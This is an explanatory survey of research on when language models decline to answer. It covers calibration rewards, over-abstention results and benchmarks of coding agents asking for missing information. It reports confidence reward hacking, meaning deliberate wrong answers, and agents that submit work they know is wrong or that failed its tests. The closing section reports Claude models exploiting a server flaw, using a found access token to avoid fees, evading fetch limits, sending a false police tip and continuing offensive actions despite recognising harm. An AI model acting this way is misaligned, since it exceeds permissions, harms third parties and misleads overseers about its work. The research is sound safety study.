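Tests of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released copies from successive stages of post-training, compared how each stage affected abstention. Training on example replies and then on preferred ones increased abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. This supports a version of Kalai and colleagues' argument in which models learn to answer when they should decline because of the reward during training, not because of published leaderboards.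 If every training problem has a solution and only the solution earns a reward, the model is never rewarded for saying that a problem has none.

The models' written reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did, so a model could point out that something was missing and still give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. In such cases, the failure comes after the model has detected the problem, when it decides whether to answer. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

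### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one mechanism that makes a model decline to answer, and found how it can fail. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. They broke down its internal activity into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a particular person, and traced how these features strengthen or suppress one another.

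When a user asks this model a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and makes the model likely to decline. Pretraining gives the model little reason to decline, so it presumably acquired this default during post-training. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features for familiar people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Other features connect Jordan with basketball and supply the answer. If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

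The researchers checked this explanation by artificially activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then stopped declining and fairly consistently answered that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. Recognising a name is a separate process from recalling facts about the person. Novelty detectors have a similar weakness, since a model can give a wrong answer to a familiar input.

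This may be another reason why models that know more are not better at declining. A larger model recognises more names, including many about which it has learned very little. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how many hallucinations arise this way, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The mechanism they found also could not make a model decline every question it should. In the question about the dog, both the animal and the drug are familiar, and the only sign that the model should decline is that the dog's weight is missing.

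## Training language models to report their confidence

Developers train most reasoning models on questions that a program can grade. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the model has no incentive to report how sure it is. Two recent methods base the reward partly on the confidence the model states, and researchers tested both on kinds of questions that were not in the training.

### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

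*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracks the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, during ordinary training of this kind. On competition mathematics, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its answers varied less in confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they left out one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. Training raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But its expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score were then both 0.37, the same as its error rate, which is what a model would score if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence was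 also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues added one term to the reward. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 0.9 confidence but only 0.01 at 0.1.

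If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.20. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance and stating 0.3 gives only 0.09.

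The correctness term is necessary because the Brier score alone would reward deliberate mistakes. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, reported with 60% confidence, would score −0.24 on average, while a nonsense answer reported with zero confidence would score a perfect 0.

Adding a point for correctness does not fix every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the expected reward for honest confidence is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65, so on harder questions the model would get a higher reward by giving a nonsense answer and reporting almost no confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking* and show that it can happen on practical datasets.

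They also prove that the Brier term's weight must not exceed 1. With a weight of 2, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports it honestly earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12. It would earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A designer who doubled the weight to make a model more careful could get one that answers wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

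Tan and colleagues offer a safer way to discourage overconfidence. One of their rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. The model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly, but a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence gets about −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. Models trained with rewards of this kind tended to be less confident than models trained with the others.

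These proofs describe the policy that earns the most reward, but training may not reach that policy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that earlier calibration methods lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

### Familiar and new questions

Damani and colleagues tested the models trained on HotpotQA on six other datasets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science, and school and competition mathematics. They also trained a second copy of the language model as a classifier to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right.

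| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | New collections: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made calibration worse on the new collections, while RLCR cut calibration error by about half. The remaining error was still seven times the error on HotpotQA. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, the university's account of the work, reports a reduction of up to 90%, but that figure applies to familiar questions.

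The ranking of answers by confidence carried over to the new collections better than the confidence levels did. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the new collections. A system that withheld its least confident answers would therefore still withhold many wrong ones, but a threshold chosen on HotpotQA would not give the same error rate elsewhere.

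Results were similar, though weaker, when the researchers trained on mathematics and tested on five other datasets. ECE was 0.45 before training, 0.49 with the ordinary reward and 0.25 with RLCR. The separation between right and wrong answers fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60. A version first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty reached an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy on the new datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

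Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on new collections fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 without the analysis. Even with the analysis, the RLCR model's confidence could be inconsistent. When it answered the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

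### A threshold that the user sets

The scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests can also serve as a training reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at ByteDance with a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With t as the confidence the user demands, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) and declining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile when

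p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) ≥ 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) ≥ (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel, leaving p ≥ t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. With a 90% chance, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

Training directly on this reward failed. Wu and colleagues drew a random t for each mathematics question and stated it in the prompt, together with the penalty. After 60 training steps the model gave fewer wrong answers, but how often it declined hardly depended on t. It declined questions even at t = 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty, and as a result it often scored below a model with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise that the changing thresholds add to the training signal. The trial was short and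 the model small, but the result suggests that a model may not learn to follow a stated penalty just because the training applies one.

In the version that worked, the model always gives an answer and a confidence q, and a separate rule shows the answer only if q ≥ t. The researchers rescaled the reward to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, which keeps the same cutoff but limits the penalty. They then averaged it over every t between 0 and 1. A right answer is shown for thresholds up to q and withheld above it, so it earns

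q + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = 2q − q²

and a wrong answer earns −q². These equal 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², so the result is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove a more general link. Giving some thresholds more weight than others produces different rewards, but honest confidence always remains a best choice and a deliberate mistake never pays.

### From mathematics to facts

Wu and colleagues used only mathematics for the confidence training, then tested their model on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. In the terms used for image classifiers, this is a covariate shift, because the questions change but each still has a right answer. The usual cause of error also changes, from faulty reasoning to a missing fact. The format stays the same, with one question, one answer and one stated confidence. Factual questions were new only to the confidence training, since the pretraining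 data had included plenty of facts.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B with the confidence reward | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

The calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE. Newer models have since replaced the three large ones. The improvement in separation is the best evidence of transfer, because a model that had only learned to state lower confidence would have a lower calibration error but would rank its answers as before.

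The remaining error is very large for a model that is right 6% of the time. If the model was overconfident at every level, training lowered its average confidence from about 0.88 to about 0.52. Its Brier score was 0.341, while stating 6% for every question would have scored about 0.055. With a cutoff of 0.5, it chose correctly between answering and declining on 54% of questions, up from 14% before training, but declining every question would have been correct on 94%.

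Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable skill and compare their small model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had almost the same calibration error. The similarity is partly a coincidence. Gemini's calibration error is close to the share of questions it got wrong, which suggests it stated almost full confidence in nearly every answer. The small model was right far less often, so it had to lower its confidence much more to reach a similar calibration error.

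Part of the gain may also have come from the mathematics training itself. On a hard mathematics test, training with ordinary rewards alone raised the separation from 0.715 to 0.786, and training with the confidence reward raised it to 0.902. The comparison on SimpleQA doesn't include a model trained with ordinary rewards, so it can't separate the effect of the confidence reward from that of the mathematics training.

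Wu and colleagues also measured confidence using the critic, which predicts reward during training. This method had the best calibration on mathematics but did worse on factual questions. Its calibration error on the hard mathematics test was 0.061, compared with 0.177 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA its error was 0.665, although the critic ranked answers slightly better there. Similarly, for image classifiers, results on familiar data were a poor guide to which method would work best on unfamiliar data.

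All these methods need marked answers, which a developer may lack for a new kind of task. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) instead rewarded a model for agreeing with itself. The model writes tasks that it judges feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight more times, and the reward is the share of judgements that match the majority. On an outside test of answerable and unanswerable questions, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 56% to 63% for one model and from 62% to 68% for another. However, a model could earn full reward for making the same mistake every time. Kale and Dhami also had to filter out very simple or very complex tasks, which the models had started to write because agreement on them was easy.

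### Confidence that stays on a few values

Later work suggests that trained confidence can remain too high because models start out reporting high confidence whether they are right or wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three recent open-weight models before any confidence training. The models reported a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their confidence in wrong answers clustered on the same few high values as their confidence in right ones.

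Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never says "30%" gets little training towards saying it, even when 30% would earn more reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states that value. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell, but its confidence got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that right and wrong answers receive the same few confidence values after RLCR.

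Damani and colleagues did see better separation on HotpotQA. Their model had not been through post-training, and the missing paragraphs gave it an obvious clue about which questions were hard. Either difference could explain the discrepancy.

Wang and colleagues address this by widening the range of confidence values the model states before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, which average to the true rate of 0.4 across all 50. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value, but it learns the reasoning only from right answers. Across 16 question sets, this preparation improved calibration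 and separation for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried, with comparable accuracy.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reserves two special outputs, takes their relative probability as the confidence, and trains that probability directly, without any sampling. Training can then lower a confidence of 0.95 towards 0.3 without the model first having to output "30%" by chance.

### Choosing the reward for "I don't know"

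Developers can also train a model to decide when to decline to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable r for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so it is better than declining when p is above (1 + r)/2. They tested Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on medical questions with four options.

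| Reward r | Chance needed to answer | Granite: right | wrong | declined | Qwen: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

With r = −0.5, a random guess among four options does as well as declining, which explains why neither model declined. With r = 0.3, Granite declined every question, an extreme case of *over-abstention*, in which a model declines questions it would have answered correctly.

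The reward did little to discourage this collapse. If Granite had answered as it did at r = 0, it would have earned 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78 ≈ 0.32 per question, compared with 0.30 for always declining. A model that is only slightly able to tell which of its answers are right gains almost nothing by answering questions instead of always declining. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the jump from 7% to 100% is far too large to be due to chance.

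Qwen was more selective, but it also lost many right answers by declining. Without the option to decline, the untrained model got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. At r = 0.3, its right answers fell by 19.5 percentage points and its wrong answers by 22. The score rises only from 35 to 38 if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, but from −30 to 17 if it subtracts three times as much.

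Reinforcement learning did not teach Granite to decline open-ended mathematics questions, where "I don't know" was not a listed option. The model had given that answer only 0.03% of the time beforehand, so there was almost nothing to reward. Jha and colleagues overcame this by first training the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then declined 39% of the mathematics questions, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. With reinforcement learning alone, it had got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the extra training step removed far more right answers than wrong ones.

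### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline questions that nobody could answer as written. Such questions made up about 30% of its reinforcement-learning questions. On these, the model received a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

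The penalty reduced over-abstention, as intended. The model refused 36.2% of answerable questions without it and 20.4% with it. But the penalty also means that a wrong answer to an answerable question earns more reward than admitting ignorance. If the model can tell that a question has an answer, it maximises its reward by guessing, however unsure it is. The reward therefore trains the model to recognise defective questions rather than the limits of its own knowledge.

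| Test | Unanswerable questions refused: before | after | Answerable questions refused: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% | 68.1% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% | 40.1% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| SelfAware | 82.3% | 91.4% | – | – |

Liang and colleagues built Abstain-Test mostly from the same collections as the model's training examples. The other two tests, Abstain-QA and SelfAware, did not appear in training. The model improved on both, but it still answered about 60% of the Abstain-QA questions it should have refused. SelfAware left less room to improve, and because the researchers counted only refusals of its unanswerable questions, a model that simply refused more often would also have scored better.

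Prompting alone achieved much of the gain on Abstain-Test. Five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2%. Training gave better explanations and higher accuracy than these prompts did, but including unanswerable questions in the training reduced the accuracy gain on answerable ones. The trained model answered 57.2% of answerable questions correctly, up from 48.8%. A version trained without the unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, but it refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

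### Stopping partway through an answer

A longer answer can be right at the start and wrong later, so refusing it entirely wastes the good part. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, trained models to stop at that point. They used example answers instead of a reward:

1. The original model writes several answers to each training question.
2. A larger model compares the answers with a reference solution and marks their errors.
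3. In a chain of reasoning or a program, the researchers delete everything from the first error onwards and write "Unsure from here". In a biography, they delete only the false statements.
4. The original model trains on the edited answers.

The researchers make the model more cautious by selecting a worse set of answers in the first step, so that the edited examples stop sooner. They trained one version of Llama3-70B on biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming together. Of its statements, 87% were correct, up from 51% with ordinary fine-tuning. However, it gave only 25% of the content needed for full answers, about half as much as the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

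That may be a better trade-off for medical advice than for a program that has to run. A variant keeps the whole answer and marks the doubtful part as uncertain, so the user can decide whether to rely on it. Each level of caution requires a separate round of training, whereas a user can change the threshold on a stated confidence at any time. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the model on the same four subjects they had trained it on, so their main results do not show whether it would stop at the right point in other subjects.

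### Does stated confidence guide the decision to answer?

A model can state a well-calibrated confidence and still make poor decisions about when to answer. Both RLCR and the successful method from Wu and colleagues leave that decision to a user or a separate rule, so their results show how useful the stated confidence could be, but not whether the model would act on it.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts alone to study a model's decision to answer or say "I don't know". After each "I don't know", the model must give its best guess, and these guesses show how many right answers it withheld.

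Models told simply to say "I don't know" when uncertain often abstained too much. Given this instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of a set of factual questions and withheld more than half of its right answers, while a small Llama model answered 0.2% of the questions. In their own prompt, Zong and colleagues asked the model to report its confidence, gave it principles about truthfulness, and stated payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and withheld 19% of its right answers.

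Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 70%. If GPT-5 mini had judged its chances correctly and followed the payoffs, at most 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 35.5% were. When the researchers instead kept the same number of answers by choosing those with the highest stated confidence, 32.3% were wrong, so an external cutoff did slightly better than the model's own choice. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Llama model, the prompt did better than the cutoff.

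## Coding agents that must notice missing information

A language model that answers a question decides once whether to answer. A *coding agent*, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs, faces that decision many times in one task, and each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose a manager asks an agent to count a racing team's quick pit stops, but nobody has told it what counts as quick. If it assumes a limit of 25 seconds, its database query, chart and summary will all depend on that number, and they will look finished even if the number is wrong. Small risks also add up here. An agent that makes 20 independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be right, gets them all right only about 36% of the time. Asking helps most before the agent has built on a wrong assumption, but the CoinRun agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin.

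An agent can also do more than answer or decline. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that different gaps need different responses. A question about yesterday's news needs a search, a twenty-digit multiplication needs a calculator, and some requests need input from a person. Adjusting the model's weights cannot supply a fact missing from all its data. The paper also shows that outside resources extend the range of inputs a system can handle, but acknowledges that this is true almost by definition. The argument covers any input for which some sequence of searches, tools and questions would work, though an agent may not choose that sequence.

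### Tasks with information removed

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how well agents choose. They took 150 programming tasks, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a large codebase, and 150 database tasks, in which it writes a query to answer a question. Annotators then removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. The study calls these gaps *blockers*:

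- Missing information makes up 42% of them. The length of a quick pit stop is one example.
- Ambiguous requests make up 36%. For instance, users may disagree about which countries are in the Middle East.
- Contradictions make up 22%. One question asks about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

The annotators rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a standard port number, and any whose answer was in the files or the database. An agent therefore cannot find the answer by searching, and has to recognise this. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when the missing information was restored.

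The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, in which a second language model plays the person. If a question targets a particular blocker, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise, including when the question is very broad, it returns "irrelevant question". One question can resolve only one blocker. A real colleague would probably be more forthcoming. In a check against human labels, the second model accepted 91% of the relevant questions, so agents sometimes get no answer to a good question.

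Most blockers become apparent only during the work, so an agent cannot settle everything by asking a list of questions at the start. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the ask_human tool.

### Scoring the questions

The benchmark's main score, ASK-F1, combines two shares. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant to a blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that its questions resolve:

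ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker. Its precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and its recall is 3/4 = 0.75, so its ASK-F1 is 0.90/1.35 ≈ 0.67. Another agent asks 40 questions and resolves all four blockers with four of them. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.10, so its ASK-F1 is only 0.18. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.55, so ASK-F1 penalizes asking too many questions much more heavily than an average would.

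An agent with a higher ASK-F1 can still do worse on the task. The benchmark is designed to pass only agents that resolve every blocker, so the agent with 0.67 fails and the one with 0.18 may pass. A user who can tolerate interruptions but not errors might prefer the second agent.

### From 75–89% to 4–24%

The four models in the main experiment passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had complete information, and 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The table separates the two kinds of task and adds two later models, for which the study reports no results with complete information.

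| Model | Database: full information | may ask | blockers found | Programming: full information | may ask | blockers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 39% | 63% | – | 15% | 35% |
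| GPT-5.5 | – | 27% | 52% | – | 32% | 55% |

Part of the fall comes from the requirement to resolve every blocker. If an agent finds each blocker with probability 0.61, its chance of finding all four in a task is 0.61⁴ ≈ 14%, and its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is about 36%, compared with the 39% of database tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed. An agent that found 90% of the blockers would find all four 66% of the time in a single attempt. An agent that finds more than half of the blockers can therefore have a pass rate almost as low as one that finds very few.

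The same calculation accounts for the largest improvement in the table. Programming tasks have 3.55 blockers on average, so raising recall from GPT-5.4's 27% to GPT-5.5's 55% should raise the pass rate from about 3% to 32%. It actually rose from 1% to 32%. The calculation fails for GPT-5.4 on database tasks, where it gives a pass rate below 1% but the model passed 17%. The blockers the model found were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

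Newer models have replaced all six. GPT-5.5 improved so much on its predecessor that the scores from the main experiment are a poor guide to how well current agents ask for missing information.

### Unnoticed gaps and ignored ones

An agent that submits a wrong answer may not have noticed that information was missing, or may have noticed and continued anyway. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures from the main experiment and found both kinds.

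The GPT models mostly missed the gaps. On database tasks, about four fifths of their reasoning failures came from false beliefs. Giving them the option to ask barely changed this, because a model that doesn't detect a gap won't ask about it. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the notes supplied with the task stated that the column did not exist in the production database.

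Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected that something was wrong. It explored at length and was the only model that wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible, but it then submitted an answer anyway. The study reports this pattern in 9 of 20 (45%) of Claude's "alignment" failures, a category for runs in which the agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. The sample is small, and the runs come from the condition in which Claude had nobody to ask. Claude should have stopped and reported the problem, but a benchmark that scores finished work gives no credit for that.

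When the models could ask, 8 of Claude's 20 such failures involved submitting an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the two kinds of failure are distinct, but the models can't be neatly sorted by which kind they show. On programming tasks, agents from every model family submitted work after seeing their tests fail.

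### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. ASK-F1 is available only at the end of a task, which makes it a weak training signal, so they split it into simpler rewards. The agent received 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. The agent in the earlier example, with three useful questions out of five, would score 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. The one that asked 40 questions, four of them useful, would score 4 × 0.3 − 36 × 0.1 + 1 = −1.4.

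This reward implies a threshold for asking, much as Chow's rule does for answering. In a task with four blockers, finding another one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If a question has probability p of finding one, it raises the expected reward when

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

or when p is above about 15%. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty for an irrelevant question. At 0.3, for example, the threshold would be about 35%.

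The researchers trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 held-out tasks of each kind. On the kind of task it was trained on, each copy asked more relevant questions, found more blockers and completed more tasks, although training did not reward completion. Each copy also improved on the other kind, but by less. With 30 tasks per test, one task changes the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences are uncertain.

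Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. The transfer is encouraging, but the two domains are similar. Both involve writing code, and both used the same agent framework, the same ask_human tool and the same three types of blocker created by annotators. Moving from a codebase to a database is a much smaller change than moving from mathematics to obscure facts, as in the tests of confidence rewards.

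Some of the gain could also come from the model learning that something is always missing, since every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers. That habit would carry over fully from databases to programming, and would annoy users whose instructions were complete. But precision also improved, which suggests that the model learned more than this, because asking more often does not by itself make the questions more relevant. Adding tasks with nothing missing would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that had learned to detect gaps would ask few questions on them.

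### Working around a restriction

The blockers in HiL-Bench concern what the user wants. An agent may instead lack access or permission, in which case it can ask for it, find a permitted alternative or stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models did none of these. They fall into four groups:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
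- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool that fetches web pages for Claude.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

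Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool it needed, which was hosted by a university. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project. A state agency charged a fee for querying its database, but the model found a working access token in the agency's public dashboard and ran its queries for free.

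The model had clearly detected an obstacle at the university, since it spent several steps getting past it, but its actions alone do not show whether it recognised a limit on what it was *allowed* to do. When a server does not respond, the problem is technical, and users often want an agent to find another route. A fee reflects someone's decision about who may have the data, so an agent that treats it as just another technical problem will break rules.

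Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false police tip without first meeting an obstacle. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named there, although the page contained no description. It left the contact fields empty and sent the form. The police later found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had investigated it.

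Anthropic interprets the submission as example content that the model produced without trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model failed to notice that the form led to real investigators. A longer list of forbidden actions would have stopped this submission, but whoever wrote the list would have to foresee every harmful action.

The clearest evidence of a model noticing a danger and continuing anyway comes from Anthropic's September 2026 analysis of more serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises. Researchers edited the transcript of one incident to give stronger signs that the setting was real rather than simulated. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged that real harm was more likely, but still took offensive actions. Better detection would not have helped, because the model had already stated the concern. In some of the original incidents, however, models tried to stop the task. Anthropic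 thinks models are unlikely to continue despite such concerns in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out an attack.

How common these incidents are remains unknown. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Most of the cases came from a review of transcripts that looked for unintended actions, so the published examples leave out the runs in which Claude met a restriction and stopped.

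Most of Anthropic's changes restrict what the agents can reach. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it took some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. It is also moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. In testing, a new blocking tool stopped every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about these cases, and an agent that looks for workarounds may find a different one. Anthropic is also modifying Claude's training, though it acknowledges that training alone is not enough, at least in the short term.
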